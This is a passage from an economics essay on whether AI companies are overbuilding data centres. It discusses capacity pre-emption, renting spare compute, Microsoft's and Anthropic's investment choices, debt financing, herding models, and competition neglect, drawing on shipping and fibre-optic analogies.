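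All four firms reason this way, so together they build 220 units for a demand of 100, even though none has overestimated anything. If each unit of shortage costs 4 and each idle unit costs 1, a firm expects to lose 30 by building 55 units and 40 by building 15, so building 55 is the right choice. Even an industry planner would choose 220 if firms couldn't share capacity and customers couldn't switch between them, because 120 idle units would cost 120, while leaving the winner 40 units short would cost 160.

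Building early is harder to defend for the industry as a whole if customers can switch firms. When a customer leaves an overloaded firm for a rival, the firm loses the sale but the industry keeps it. A firm's estimate of what a shortage costs therefore includes some business stealing, meaning sales that move to a rival instead of disappearing.

### Renting to the winner

The losers could rent their spare capacity to the winner. If each of the four firms builds 25 units, the three losers have 10 each to spare, and the winner can rent all 30 and reach 55. The industry would then need only 100 units, instead of the 220 it would need if each firm built 55.

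Some computing capacity already moves between rival AI developers. Microsoft trains its own models but also supplies computing power to OpenAI, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2025 that it was buying capacity from Oracle. CoreWeave is a neocloud, a company whose main business is renting out AI chips, and its customers in 2026 include Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*. When one of these rivals gives up chips at the end of a contract, another can rent them.

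Rental works less well when capacity is tight. In the example with 25 units each, the winner needs every spare unit the three losers have, so each loser could charge almost as much as the shortage would cost the winner. A little more total capacity would make the losers compete and bring the price down. A firm that expects to pay the higher price has good reason to build its own capacity. The losers may also refuse to rent at any price if they think the winner's next model will take their remaining customers.

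Spare hardware must also suit the firm renting it. Nadella warned that a company with infrastructure designed for a single model was "one tweak away" from having an outdated network. Renting out chips also helps only when the uncertainty is about which firm will win. If demand for AI as a whole falls short, firms will all have spare chips at the same time and struggle to find renters.

### Microsoft tries waiting

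Microsoft tested the value of waiting when it slowed its data-centre leasing. In *Microsoft's Datacenter Freeze*, Patel, Eliahou Ontiveros and Barkin (2025) say they told clients in December 2024 that the company was leaving several leases, and they put the slowdown in its own construction at 1.5 gigawatts. In February 2025 the brokerage TD Cowen reported that Microsoft had stopped turning preliminary agreements into formal leases, a tactic Meta had used when it cut its own spending. The brokerage also saw a "material slowdown in international leasing" (Fortune, 2025). Around that time Nadella spoke of an "overbuild" of AI systems (Tom's Hardware, *Microsoft CEO says there is an 'overbuild' of AI systems*).

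Nadella explained the pause in a November 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. One reason was that he wanted the option to wait for newer chips. Nvidia had begun to release chip generations faster, each with different power and cooling needs, and he did not want to be stuck with "four or five years of depreciation on one generation". He also didn't want Microsoft to become the host for a single customer, OpenAI, and he wanted capacity in more countries, partly because of rules on where data may be kept. He said Microsoft still wanted to grow but was changing what it built and when.

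Dylan Patel, who worked on *Microsoft's Datacenter Freeze*, said in the interview that Google, Meta, Amazon and Oracle took over sites Microsoft had given up during the pause. He had cut his forecast of Microsoft's 2028 capacity from 12–13 gigawatts to about 9.5, and he expected Oracle, once a fifth of Microsoft's size, to overtake it by the end of 2027. Pre-emption theory predicts this pattern. By the time of the interview, Microsoft was short of capacity in some regions and was renting from neoclouds, and it still couldn't meet demand in October 2026.

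Microsoft's shortage does not prove that its pause was a mistake, because Alphabet kept building and was short of capacity at the same time. The gap in Dylan Patel's forecast is also for 2028, so it can explain only part of a shortage in 2026. Microsoft's capital expenditure still rose by more than half in 2025, so the pause is evidence only about holding back on certain sites and one chip generation. Nadella was also explaining the decision a year later, when he could no longer say that demand had been weak. Microsoft probably lost some business that it would now like to have, but its accounts don't show what the older chips would have earned, so we can't tell whether it lost more than it saved by not buying them.

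### Anthropic and the cost of being wrong

Under the newsvendor rule, every idle unit costs the same. But for a company without a large older business, the last idle units can cost far more than the first, because they can bankrupt it. Dario Amodei described this danger in the February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel mentioned above.

Anthropic's revenue had been growing tenfold a year and was about $10 billion a year at the start of 2026. At that pace it would reach $100 billion by the end of 2026 and $1 trillion by the end of 2027. Because a data centre takes a year or two to build or reserve, Anthropic would have to decide immediately whether to buy enough computing for $1 trillion in revenue. Amodei put the full commitment at $5 trillion, or $1 trillion a year for five years. If revenue grew only fivefold a year, it would reach $250 billion by the end of 2027, a quarter of the yearly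 bill. He preferred to buy enough for "hundreds of billions, not trillions", and risk turning customers away.

Patel objected that if a competitor was buying a trillion dollars' worth of compute, a company would gain a lot by buying more. Amodei agreed that it would gain something but said the competitor might go bankrupt first. This is an unusual argument for waiting, since it depends on the rival's haste putting the rival itself in danger. Amodei also thought that some other companies "have not written down the spreadsheet", though he is not a neutral judge of them.

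Amodei's account makes ordinary mistakes in forecasting demand look less damaging than the executives suggest. In his simplified model, a developer spends $100 billion a year on computing power. It uses half to serve customers, who pay $150 billion, and half to train new models, leaving a profit of $50 billion. If customers want only half as much, revenue drops to $75 billion and the developer loses $25 billion, but its researchers get the chips that customers didn't need. If customers want 40 percent more, profit rises to $110 billion, but the researchers are left with $30 billion of computing power instead of $50 billion. A shortage therefore raises profit at first but hurts the developer later if its next model is worse than a rival's.

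Anthropic has since committed to far more. Its draft share-offering documents listed over $500 billion in spending commitments for computing and infrastructure, according to 董 in *银行撤退、债券折价，AI建设潮的钱不好借了*, a Chinese-language article on AI lending. The November 2026 filing puts future commitments at about $895 billion, according to Fortune (November 2026) in *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter...*. That is less than a fifth of the $5 trillion that Amodei had ruled out, but about thirteen times the company's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate of $17 billion per quarter.

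Anthropic's revenue was about twelve times as high as a year earlier, so the tenfold annual growth had continued. But revenue grew 47 percent over the previous quarter, a rate that comes to a little under fivefold a year, close to the case in which Amodei said a bigger purchase would have ruined the company. The danger from its actual commitments depends on when the payments are due and how many of them Anthropic can get out of. Parekh reports that it can walk away from a $45 billion deal with the neocloud Nscale if a large project in West Virginia runs late.

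### How haste becomes commitment

A company in a queue for chips or power has to commit money before it knows whether it will need them. After that, better information is less useful. Suppose a company has spent $6 billion on an $8.2 billion campus when it learns that the campus will earn only $4 billion. It would not have started had it known this, but finishing costs another $2.2 billion and brings in $4 billion, so it should finish. Construction can therefore continue long after the reasons for it have weakened.

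A contract can bind a company even when a data centre has no power. Oracle is renting a data centre project in New Mexico whose developer borrowed $18 billion. When the power supply was delayed, Oracle sent the developer a force majeure notice, a request to suspend its obligations because of events outside its control. According to 董's summary of reporting by The Information, people familiar with the loan said Oracle would have to pay the rent even if the project never got power.

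Intermediaries such as CoreWeave let their customers keep part of the option to wait. CoreWeave leases data centres for 15 years or more and rents out the capacity for shorter terms, Parekh notes. This means CoreWeave gives up its own option to wait and, with $72 billion of liabilities, bears the risk of falling demand instead of Meta or Microsoft.

In circular deals, suppliers help pay for their customers' purchases. Chipmakers typically guarantee the main loans that AI companies use to buy their chips, as well as the rent on the companies' data centres, according to Reuters' *Banks, investors grow wary of AI debt, spooked by market selloff* (2026). SoftBank owns most of SB Energy, a data centre developer that Nvidia and OpenAI have also backed. OpenAI is also due to provide most of SB Energy's $430 billion of contracted future revenue. SB Energy needs $174 billion of capital to earn that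 revenue and, as Parekh reports, has not yet completed a data centre.

The newsvendor rule shows how a guarantee can speed up building. If each missing unit costs 4 and each idle unit costs 2, a firm in the four-firm example should build 15 units. If the chipmaker bears half the cost of idle units, the firm's own cost drops to 1 and it should build 55, even though each idle unit still costs the two companies 2 in total. Such a guarantee can be sensible, since a chipmaker knows its market and may be able to find new users for chips that a failed customer leaves behind. Finding new users would be hardest when many customers failed together, which is also when the most guarantees would fall due.

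A company that borrows must make its debt payments however little it earns. In *Financing the AI boom*, a Bank for International Settlements bulletin, Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees (2026) expect companies to rely less on their own cash and more on borrowing, with private credit (loans from investment funds instead of banks) growing fast. They judge the risks to financial stability to be moderate, as long as AI companies meet high earnings expectations. Shontell (2026) writes in *Alphabet’s chief investment officer responds to Jefferies warning* that private credit to AI-related companies has passed $200 billion by some estimates. Alphabet's long-term debt was about $98 billion in June 2026, more than four times its level a year earlier.

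### Tighter lending in autumn 2026

Lenders became more cautious in the second half of 2026. Worldwide borrowing for AI fell from $113 billion in June to $23 billion in September, according to Parekh. A developer building a data centre for Meta had to sell its bonds at 98.5 cents on the dollar, although they paid 7.875 percent interest. 董 reports that the three similar deals since July had also sold at a discount, compared with three of the ten before them. 金融界's *AI债务融资激增 华尔街信贷市场开始担忧吃不消* (2026) reports that at the end of October the cost of insuring against default by Broadcom, SpaceX and Oracle had risen to levels more usual for risky borrowers, but that the big technology companies still raised tens of billions of dollars that week.

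By 9 November some banks were reluctant to lend even with a guarantee from Google or Anthropic, sources told Reuters. Lenders were examining the conditions under which large customers could cancel, and borrowers had shelved some planned bond sales. Doubts about AI revenue were part of the reason, but many lenders also held as much AI debt as they wanted and worried about power delays and local opposition to data centres. The pullback is therefore only weak evidence that the industry has built too much.

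Expensive debt makes idle capacity cost more, which affects the decision of when to build. 董 gives the example of a project that has to return 12 percent. If borrowing costs nearly as much, almost nothing is left for the owner. In the four-firm example, a firm that built 55 units when idle capacity cost it 1 should build only 15 once that cost exceeds 1.33. Real firms face a smoother range of possible demand, so they would cut back more gradually, but a modest rise in borrowing costs can still lead a firm to drop a large project.

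The effect varies widely between companies. The extra interest that investors demand on ten-year hyperscaler bonds rose by about half a percentage point during 2026, which adds $50 million a year to the cost of borrowing $10 billion. One of CoreWeave's bonds was yielding more than 15 percent in October, and at that rate borrowing $10 billion would cost over $1.5 billion a year. Some weaker companies still borrow at high rates because they care more about opening quickly than about the interest. Others have had to change or delay their fundraising. Nebius, a neocloud, replaced a planned bond sale with a $3.5 billion secured loan, and SB Energy put its share offering on hold.

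Amazon and Alphabet said in October that they would spend more in 2027, but that was before the sharpest part of the pullback. If weaker rivals can no longer bid for sites and power, the richest companies have less reason to fear losing those sites and that power, and can more easily wait for the next chip generation. They could also buy what their rivals can't finance.

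## Copying rivals: herding among firms

Firms may copy their rivals to learn from them, or because their managers want to protect their own careers. Learning from rivals can lead a whole industry into a mistake even when every firm reasons correctly.

### How a cascade starts

In a 1992 paper, Abhijit Banerjee imagined 100 people choosing in turn between two restaurants, A and B. They all start out thinking A is slightly more likely to be better. Each then gets a private tip. Ninety-nine hear that B is better, but the one who hears that A is better chooses first. The second diner works out what the first must have heard, and since the two tips cancel, follows the initial lean towards A. The third diner learns nothing from the second's choice, because the second would have picked A whatever they had heard. The third is therefore in the same position as the second and also picks A, as does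 everyone after them. All 100 people end up in A, although nearly all the tips favoured B.

In an informational cascade, each person does best by following the others, whatever their own information suggests. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1992), in *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades*, calculated how often cascades lead to the wrong choice. To apply their model to data centres, suppose building is equally likely to be worthwhile or not, and each firm has a private forecast that is right 70 percent of the time. The firms decide one after another, and each sees what the earlier firms did but not their forecasts. An indifferent firm tosses a coin.

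Suppose building is in fact a mistake. The first firm follows its forecast, so it builds with a probability of 0.3. If the second firm's forecast is also good, it builds too. If its forecast is bad, the two forecasts cancel and it tosses a coin. The probability that both build is therefore

0.3 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.195.

The third firm sees that both earlier firms have built. Even if its own forecast is unfavorable, it should put the chance that building is worthwhile at 57 percent, so it builds. The fourth firm learns nothing from that decision, so it is in the same position as the third, and a wrong cascade has started.

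There is a 0.21 probability that one of the first two firms builds and the other doesn't. Their decisions then cancel, and the third firm is in the same position as the first. Including later pairs of firms, the probability that a wrong cascade eventually forms is 0.195/(1 − 0.21), or about 0.25. The same calculation applies when building is worthwhile, so there is also about a 25 percent chance that everyone wrongly holds back.

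Copying is still sensible for each firm, since a firm that relied on its own forecast would be wrong 30 percent of the time. But it leaves the group less accurate than it could be. Five firms that pooled their forecasts and followed the majority would be wrong only 16 percent of the time, and the risk of error would keep falling with more firms. In a cascade, that risk stays near 25 percent however many firms join.

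### What breaks a cascade

The hundredth firm to build in a cascade has no better reason for confidence than the third, so a little public news can change everyone's behaviour. In the example, a published forecast as reliable as one firm's private forecast is enough. If it is bad, a firm whose own forecast is also bad will put the chance that building is worthwhile at 36 percent and hold back. Firms then act on their own information again, and later firms can learn from their choices.

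Bikhchandani and colleagues calculated how much public news helps when private signals are right 75 percent of the time. Without public news, cascades lead to the right choice in 81 percent of cases. This rises to 86 percent with an average of one public signal per 1,000 decisions, and to 98 percent with ten. A well-informed firm that decides late can also break a cascade, because it trusts its own information more than the crowd's.

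Whether firms herd on the wrong action also depends partly on whether the choice is yes-or-no. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite a 1991 result by Lee that behaviour generally converges on the correct action when people can choose from a continuous range. A firm's decision about how much to build reveals more about its forecast than a decision about whether to build.

### Being wrong in company

Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, gave a different reason for copying. In their model, managers who care about their reputations in the labour market may mimic other managers and ignore their own information.

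An invented example shows why. Half of all managers are skilled. Skilled managers all see the same forecast, which is right 80 percent of the time, while unskilled managers see forecasts no better than a coin toss. Nobody, including the manager herself, knows whether a manager is skilled. Two managers each decide whether to build, and their employers later see whether demand was strong. If the employers assume both managers followed their own forecasts, they judge each manager as follows.

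| The manager was | Chance that she is skilled |
|---|---|
| Wrong alone | 13% |
| Wrong together with the other manager | 46% |
| Right alone | 53% |
| Right together with the other manager | 65% |

Two managers who make the same mistake may both be skilled and unlucky. But two skilled managers would never disagree, so a manager who is wrong alone looks much worse.

If the first manager has built and the second has a bad forecast, the two forecasts cancel out, leaving an even chance of strong demand. If employers expect the second manager to copy, they learn nothing when she does, and her reputation stays at 50 percent. If she holds back, they infer that her forecast was bad. Her reputation will then be 53 percent if she turns out to be right and 13 percent if she is wrong. She builds because the average of those, 33 percent, is lower than the 50 percent she keeps by copying.

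The manager would still build even if she had much more evidence against it, as long as her employers didn't know about that evidence. Holding back would be better for her reputation only if she thought the chance of strong demand was below about 8 percent. A firm in a cascade needs much less contrary evidence to change course, because it wants to make the right investment and will hold back once it thinks that chance is below 50 percent.

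Scharfstein and Stein thought this kind of herding required skilled managers to have similar information. Ottaviani and Sørensen showed in a published comment that herding in Scharfstein and Stein's model generally doesn't require this. Even if the skilled managers in the example made independent forecasts, holding back would give the second manager an average reputation of 45 percent, less than the 50 percent she gets by copying.

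Pay can have a similar effect. Bikhchandani and colleagues cite work by Jeffrey Zwiebel showing that managers may stick to an inferior industry standard if their employers judge them against rivals. A manager who would lose her job if her firm fell far behind its rivals can remove that risk by making the same investments as they do. But a bonus for coming first would encourage her to do something different, so the effect depends on the contract.

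Investors face the same pressure to copy rivals. Edward Chancellor, a Reuters Breakingviews columnist, argued in The Sun, a Malaysian newspaper, that fund managers who avoid AI shares risk "extreme underperformance" and the loss of clients. If they buy with everyone else, they risk large losses at some unknown later date. The pressure to buy could make it cheaper for companies that spend heavily on AI to raise money, even if their executives aren't copying anyone.

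### Why similar spending does not prove copying

Hyperscalers could all increase their spending because they see the same demand. Figures from OpenRouter, a service that connects users to hundreds of AI models, give an idea of how fast that demand has grown. In September 2025 it handled 21 trillion tokens, the fragments of text that models read and write. In the first 27 days of September 2026 it handled 483 trillion, about 23 times as many. *The Rise of Agents and the Labor Market* (Borri, Cheremukhin and colleagues, 2026) reports these figures and estimates that OpenRouter carries about 2 percent of the world's AI use. OpenRouter's growth may overstate the growth in total use, since it could have taken business from other services, but a cloud company would hardly need to watch its rivals to notice a change of this size.

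Borri and colleagues also looked at firms whose share prices tend to move with AI use. Firms one standard deviation more exposed in this way had about 9 percent higher growth in capital expenditure. We would expect this if firms were responding to demand, but the study measures an association and covers listed companies in general, not just hyperscalers.

One firm's investment may also raise the return on another's. When Amazon builds capacity, more businesses redesign their work around AI, and some of them later buy from Microsoft. A larger market for accelerators also attracts suppliers of memory and cooling equipment, which every data centre needs. Microsoft would then benefit from building when Amazon builds, even if it had learned nothing from Amazon and its managers did not fear being wrong alone. For this reason, *Herd Behavior and Cascading in Capital Markets* (Hirshleifer and Teoh,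 2001) separates such payoff effects from reputation and learning.

### Do firms respond to their peers' investment?

To detect copying, a researcher needs a change in one firm's investment that its rival had no reason of its own to make. Bustamante and Frésard found a way to get one in *Does Firm Investment Respond to Peers' Investment?* (2017). They give the example of two furniture makers, one in Austin and one in Boston. Firms in the same city tend to invest together, partly because they share local information, so the investment of unrelated Boston firms, such as shoemakers, helps to predict the Boston furniture maker's. The Austin firm presumably lacks that local information. If it invests more when Boston's shoemakers do, it is probably responding to the Boston furniture maker.

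Bustamante and Frésard applied this method to 6,592 American public companies between 1996 and 2011. The average firm invested 36 percent of the value of its fixed assets each year. When peers' investment was one standard deviation higher, a firm raised its own by 3.7 percentage points, or about 10 percent of that average. As a check, they replaced each peer with a random firm from the same city but in an unrelated business. Across 1,000 such tests, the average effect was almost zero.

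The estimate is imprecise. Its standard error implies a range of roughly 0.7 to 6.7 points, which includes the 4.6 points by which firms' investment moved together in the raw data. The study therefore gives good evidence that firms respond to their peers, but we can't tell from it how much of their common movement this explains. The effect was positive in 61 of 76 industries, though statistically significant at the 5 percent level in only 16. In the published version (2021), Bustamante and Frésard still find that the effect holds across a large majority of sectors.

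The differences between firms are more useful for judging the AI boom. Young firms, small firms and firms with volatile share prices followed their peers more closely, as expected if they lacked information. The effect was also stronger in concentrated industries, where small firms can learn from large ones. Firms whose products closely resembled their peers' followed them less. This counts against the explanation that firms were responding to the same demand, because firms with similar products should face the most similar demand. Bustamante and Frésard conclude that firms were mostly learning from each other, and that managers' concern for their reputations is unlikely to explain the results.

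Bao and Götz also found, in *Local peer effects and corporate investment*, that firms respond to their neighbours' investment. They used increases in state corporate taxes, which affect some firms' investment more than others'. Investment in physical assets affected only neighbours' investment in physical assets, and the same was true of intangible assets. So firms seem to react to what their neighbours are buying, and not just to general optimism.

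Firms may also learn from their rivals' share prices. *Learning from Peers' Stock Prices and Corporate Investment* (Foucault and Frésard, 2012) found that a one-standard-deviation rise in peers' valuations is associated with a 5.9 percent increase in a firm's investment. This could reflect good news that affects both the firm and its peers. But *Ripple Effects of Noise on Corporate Investment* (Dessaint, Foucault and colleagues, 2016) found that firms cut investment after falls in peers' share prices that had nothing to do with business prospects. Managers apparently can't tell such noise from real information. The effect was weaker where managers were better informed.

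None of these studies is about AI, and hyperscalers are very different from the typical firm studied. Hyperscalers are large and old and have plenty of data on their own customers, so the results suggest that they would copy rivals relatively little. Smaller cloud companies are more like the followers in these studies.

### How investors reacted to spending plans

If share prices rewarded companies for joining the race, executives would have a reason to join regardless of their own forecasts. The table lists some share price reactions from 2025 and 2026. *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club* (Phillips, 2026) describes the fall in Meta's shares in October 2026, and Chittum gives the reactions for the other three companies that month. Chancellor reports the rise in Oracle's shares.

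| Date | Company | News about AI plans | Other news | Share price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2025 | Oracle | Cloud infrastructure revenue to reach $144 billion by 2030 | – | Up 36% |
| October 2025 | Meta | Still higher spending in 2026 | – | Fell sharply |
| Early 2026 | Amazon | Plan $44 billion above expectations | – | Down 6% |
| Early 2026 | Meta | Spending to nearly double | Forecast of 30% revenue growth | Up 10% |
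| October 2026 | Meta | Lower end of forecast raised, no figure for 2027 | Revenue and adjusted earnings beat estimates | Down 7% |
| October 2026 | Microsoft | Quarterly spending below forecasts | Results beat estimates | Up 4% |
| October 2026 | Alphabet | $51.4 billion spent in a quarter | Revenue and earnings missed estimates | Down almost 13% |
| October 2026 | Amazon | $220 billion forecast unchanged | Revenue and earnings missed estimates | Down 7% |

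Few of these cases isolate the effect of spending on share prices. Alphabet's search revenue grew 12 percent when analysts had expected 15 percent, so its shares might have fallen even if it had spent less. Microsoft spent less partly because other companies delivered late, so investors were not rewarding a decision to hold back.

Meta's shares fell 7 percent in October 2026 even though its results were better than expected. The company had raised only the lower end of its capital spending forecast, by $5 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Four Tech Giants Forecast Up to $740 Billion in 2026 Capital Spending* (2026). If Meta was worth even $1 trillion, the fall erased $70 billion of its value. Investors must have been reacting to more than the extra $5 billion, perhaps to the lack of a figure for 2027 or to Meta's negative free cash flow.

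The reactions do show that investors weren't rewarding spending alone. Shares rose when a company promised revenue along with its spending, and by October 2026 even good results weren't always enough. Some fund managers had been hoping for restraint since the summer. Alexis Bossard of Edmond de Rothschild Asset Management told Reuters that it would "definitely be a relief for hyperscalers" once they stopped increasing capital expenditure (Masoni, 2026, *Analysis-Among AI crowd, some investors position for slower hyperscaler spending growth*). An executive who wanted to please the market that autumn would have had good reason to announce a smaller budget, but Amazon and Alphabet announced larger ones for 2027.

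### Can shareholders stop the spending?

In *Hyperscalers won't stop spending until shareholders make them*, Hoffman (2026) thinks that only pressure from owners will end the boom. Owners can press a company by voting, selling their shares or refusing to buy new ones.

Shareholders have little power to change spending by voting at Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg has control, or at Alphabet, whose founders have long held a majority of the votes. They can sell their shares, which lowers the price but takes no money from the company. Selling is more of a threat when the company needs to raise cash, because a lower share price means it has to give away more of its future profits to raise the same amount. Alphabet's free cash flow was minus $9 billion in the third quarter of 2026, according to Subhani (2026), in *Investor scrutiny of the AI spending boom is rising*, and Amazon's was minus $42.4 billion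 over the past year. In June, Semafor reported that Alphabet was selling new shares and that Oracle planned to raise up to $25 billion from shares and similar securities.

Even so, the richest companies can resist shareholder pressure for some time. Meta had more than $82 billion in cash and marketable securities in October, and Phillips notes that the company is creating a new class of shares that would raise money without weakening Zuckerberg's control. Shareholders and the lenders who became more cautious that autumn can put more pressure on companies with less cash.

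Hoffman's argument also doesn't depend on herding. Shareholders might need to stop a company that was copying its rivals, one in a prisoner's dilemma, or one whose founder wanted to build the best model at any cost.

### Apple stays out

Apple's example suggests that firms can resist the pressure to follow their rivals. It reported capital expenditure of about $12.7 billion in the fiscal year to September 2025, less than a tenth of what Amazon spent that calendar year, even though observers widely regarded Apple as behind in AI. *AI Adoption in S&P 500 Firms* (Yu, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to score large American companies' annual reports from 1 (no sign of AI adoption) to 5 (AI at the core of the business). Every member of the "Magnificent Seven" group of leading technology stocks except Apple has scored 5 since 2023.

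Apple could stay out partly because it could rent computing from companies that did not. Subhani reports that Apple is one of more than 100 significant Google Cloud customers that run AI on Google's own chips. Renting lets Apple wait to see which models and chips turn out best, though it risks depending on a rival. Staying out was also easier for Apple because it earns most of its money from devices and has no large cloud business to defend. Its example shows that a very large company can decline to follow its rivals, but is weak evidence of what would have happened to Microsoft or Amazon if they had done the same.

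Most other large companies did not join the spending either. Yu and colleagues find that the technology sector's enormous capital expenditure is confined to fewer than six firms, and that among large companies generally, adopting AI is not associated with higher capital expenditure. The big spenders are mainly companies that sell computing power or develop leading models. If the spending were a fashion, it might have spread more widely, but reputational herding could still operate within this small group because investors compare its members with each other.

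### Which kind of herding fits the AI boom?

The informational cascade model fits hyperscalers badly. In the model, a firm decides once, chooses only whether to build, and never sees how earlier investments turned out. Hyperscalers revise their budgets every quarter, choose how much to spend, and can see their own orders and their rivals' published revenue. This information should break a mistaken cascade fairly quickly. Yet spending kept rising through several pieces of bad public news, including the release of DeepSeek's cheap AI model in January 2025.

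After Microsoft paused leasing, Google, Meta, Amazon and Oracle took over its sites, which is also hard to explain as a cascade. Microsoft knew more than most companies about demand for AI because it supplied OpenAI. If its rivals had been basing their building plans on what others seemed to know, its retreat should have worried them.

Hyperscalers may still learn from rivals in a weaker way. This year's orders are a poor guide to demand in 2029, and a hyperscaler may know little more about that demand than its competitors do. But their information overlaps, because the same few developers rent from several of them. Suppose Anthropic orders capacity from both Amazon and Google. If Google then treats Amazon's expansion as independent confirmation of strong demand, it counts Anthropic's forecast twice.

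These objections are weaker against reputational herding. Private data does not prevent it, since the manager in the example copied her rival even when she had good reason to think the investment was bad. Repetition does not prevent it either if employers continue to judge her against other managers each quarter. The falls in share prices in October 2026 don't rule it out, because Alphabet, Amazon and Meta shares fell within about a week of each other, which makes it hard to blame any one chief executive.

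The pattern of spending gives little support to the idea that executives copy rivals to protect their jobs. Executives whom shareholders can dismiss should be the most anxious to do what their rivals do, while a controlling founder has less to fear from making a different choice and being wrong. Yet Meta and Alphabet, which their founders control, plan the largest increases for 2026. At the midpoints of their forecasts, Meta will nearly double its spending and Alphabet will more than double it, compared with increases of 63 percent at Amazon and 44 percent at Microsoft. Four companies are too few for a firm conclusion, and founders may have other reasons to overspend, but fear of dismissal is probably not the main cause of the boom.

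As long as customers want more capacity than hyperscalers can supply, a firm copying its rivals and a firm serving its customers will place much the same orders for chips. It would be strong evidence of herding if a hyperscaler matched its rivals' spending even after demand from its own customers had weakened.

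## Underestimating what rivals are building

Competition neglect occurs when a firm forgets that its rivals are responding to the same demand. It is nearly the opposite of herding, in which a firm pays too much attention to its rivals. If a herding firm learned that a rival had ordered more data centres than expected, it would see a reason to order more itself. A firm with competition neglect would realise that future prices will be lower than it had thought, and order less.

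In *Waves in Ship Prices and Investment*, Greenwood and Hanson (2013) argue that a firm should ask how to respond to high demand, given how its competitors will respond. That is hard to work out, so the firm may instead answer the easier question of what to do if nobody else reacted. Greenwood and Hanson cite the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's view that this error is worse when firms wait a long time to see the results of their decisions, as they do when construction takes years.

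### How a building delay turns a shortage into a glut

Suppose 100 small companies each rent out 10 megawatts of computing capacity. A megawatt costs 100 a year to own and run, and rents for the same amount. Demand then rises, and because nobody can open new capacity for two years, the rental price jumps to 140. Every 10 megawatts the industry adds will lower the price by 1. Expanding quickly is expensive, so each company orders 3 megawatts for every 10 it expects the future price to be above 100.

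| How much of its rivals' expansion each company foresees | Total ordered (megawatts) | Price each company expects | Price when the capacity opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 300 | 110 | 110 |
| Half of it | 480 | 116 | 92 |
| None of it | 1,200 | 140 | 20 |

Each of the 100 companies judges demand correctly but plans as if it alone were expanding, so it expects the price to stay at 140 and orders 12 megawatts. One such order would hardly affect the price, but all 100 together push it down to 20. Even if the companies foresee half of their rivals' expansion, the price still falls below cost.

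Without the delay, the price would fall as the first data centres opened, and companies that had not yet ordered would correct the error by ordering less. With a two-year delay, the price stays at 140 until the new capacity opens, so a company that looks only at the price may order again in the second year.

### Booms and busts in shipping

Greenwood and Hanson looked for this pattern in dry bulk shipping, the transport of goods such as iron ore, coal and grain. A new ship arrives 18 to 36 months after it is ordered. They used monthly data from the shipbroker Clarkson for 1976 to 2011 to calculate what an investor would have earned by buying a five-year-old ship of a common size, leasing it out for a year and selling it. On average, the investor would have earned 6 percentage points a year more than safe government bonds paid.

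Returns on ships were much lower after good times. When ship earnings were one standard deviation higher, the return over the next year was 8.8 percentage points lower. When orders for new ships over the past year were one standard deviation higher, the return was 11.2 percentage points lower. The largest boom followed a surge in Chinese demand for iron ore. The price of a ship rose from $14 million in 2001 to $89 million in December 2007, and by August 2008 owners had ordered new ships equal to more than 75 percent of the existing fleet. An investor who bought a ship in December 2007 lost 76 percent within a year.

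An earlier episode, which Greenwood and Hanson take from the shipping economist Martin Stopford, shows the error more clearly. Many owners ordered ships in 1983 despite low lease rates because they expected trade to recover. It did in 1984, but so many new ships arrived that rates barely rose, and the slump lasted until mid-1986.

Greenwood and Hanson found that ship earnings and prices became more volatile after booms, so investors were accepting lower returns for more risk, not knowingly giving up returns for safety. In the estimates that best explained the data, owners behaved as if they foresaw about half of their rivals' response and expected 80 percent of a rise in demand to last into the next year, when the true figure was 68 percent. The model fit the data only with both errors, because an owner who fully understood the competition would not pay a high price for a ship even if demand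 seemed likely to last. Greenwood and Hanson (2015) reach the same conclusion in the published version of the study.

These beliefs are inferred from prices and orders, because nobody asked the owners what they expected. The result also may not hold for all shipping. A master's thesis, *An analysis of irrational behaviour in container shipping*, found that owners of container ships also expected high earnings to last longer than they did. But the link between heavy investment and low returns was not statistically significant in its sample, so the thesis rejected competition neglect.

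### An experiment on entering a market

In a 1999 paper, Colin Camerer and Dan Lovallo reported an experiment in which groups of players decided simultaneously whether to enter a market. The players were told how many entrants could win. The winners shared $50, with the best-ranked receiving the most, and every other entrant lost $10, so five losing entrants cancelled out the winnings. Ranks were random in some rounds and in others depended on how well the players would later do at puzzles or a quiz.

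More players entered when ranks depended on skill, so entrants earned less. The difference was greatest in sessions where the experimenters told volunteers in advance that skill would affect their pay. In the skill rounds of those sessions, entrants as a group typically lost money. People who thought they were good at quizzes had signed up, and they seem to have forgotten that the others had signed up for the same reason. Camerer and Lovallo called this reference group neglect, as Collins explains in *Overconfidence*.

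Players also had to forecast how many others would enter, and their forecasts were fairly accurate. They entered a market they knew would be crowded because they expected to do better than the other entrants. The experiment is therefore better evidence that people underestimate their rivals' ability than that they overlook the number of rivals. AI developers could make the same mistake even with perfect information about each other's data centres, if each expected its own next model to be the best.

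People do not always overrate themselves this way. Collins describes a 2007 experiment by Moore and colleagues in which too many people entered markets that looked easy and too few entered markets that looked hard. If that carries over to AI, excess entry is more likely among companies renting out standard chips than among those trying to train the most capable models.

### The fibre boom and a false statistic

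American companies rushed to build long-distance fibre-optic networks after a 1996 law opened the telecommunications market to more competition. The internet was also becoming a mass business. Hogendorn (2004), in *Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001*, counted seven companies with such networks in 1996 and 19 in 2001. Their combined routes grew from about 104,000 miles to 396,000.

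Many people in the industry believed that internet traffic was doubling every three or four months. Andrew Odlyzko found in *Internet growth* that American traffic had grown that fast only briefly, in 1995 and 1996, and had otherwise roughly doubled each year. Simple arithmetic could have shown that the claim was false. Doubling every three months means growing 16-fold a year, or almost 17-million-fold between the end of 1994 and the end of 2000. Odlyzko calculated that each of 500 million users would then have been moving about 1.5 million bits a second around the clock, when most had modems that could carry at most 28,000. Yet in 2000 the head of Level 3, one of the new network companies, cited the claim to financial analysts as proof that the supply of fibre could not keep up with demand.

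Part of the confusion seems to have come from UUNET, a large internet network owned by the telecoms company WorldCom. In a message to a network engineers' mailing list, Odlyzko (2010) explained that UUNET's executives had mostly said that the network's capacity, not the internet's traffic, was doubling every 100 days. A competitor should have taken such growth in a rival's capacity as a warning of lower prices, but if it mistook the figure for growth in demand, it had a reason to build more.

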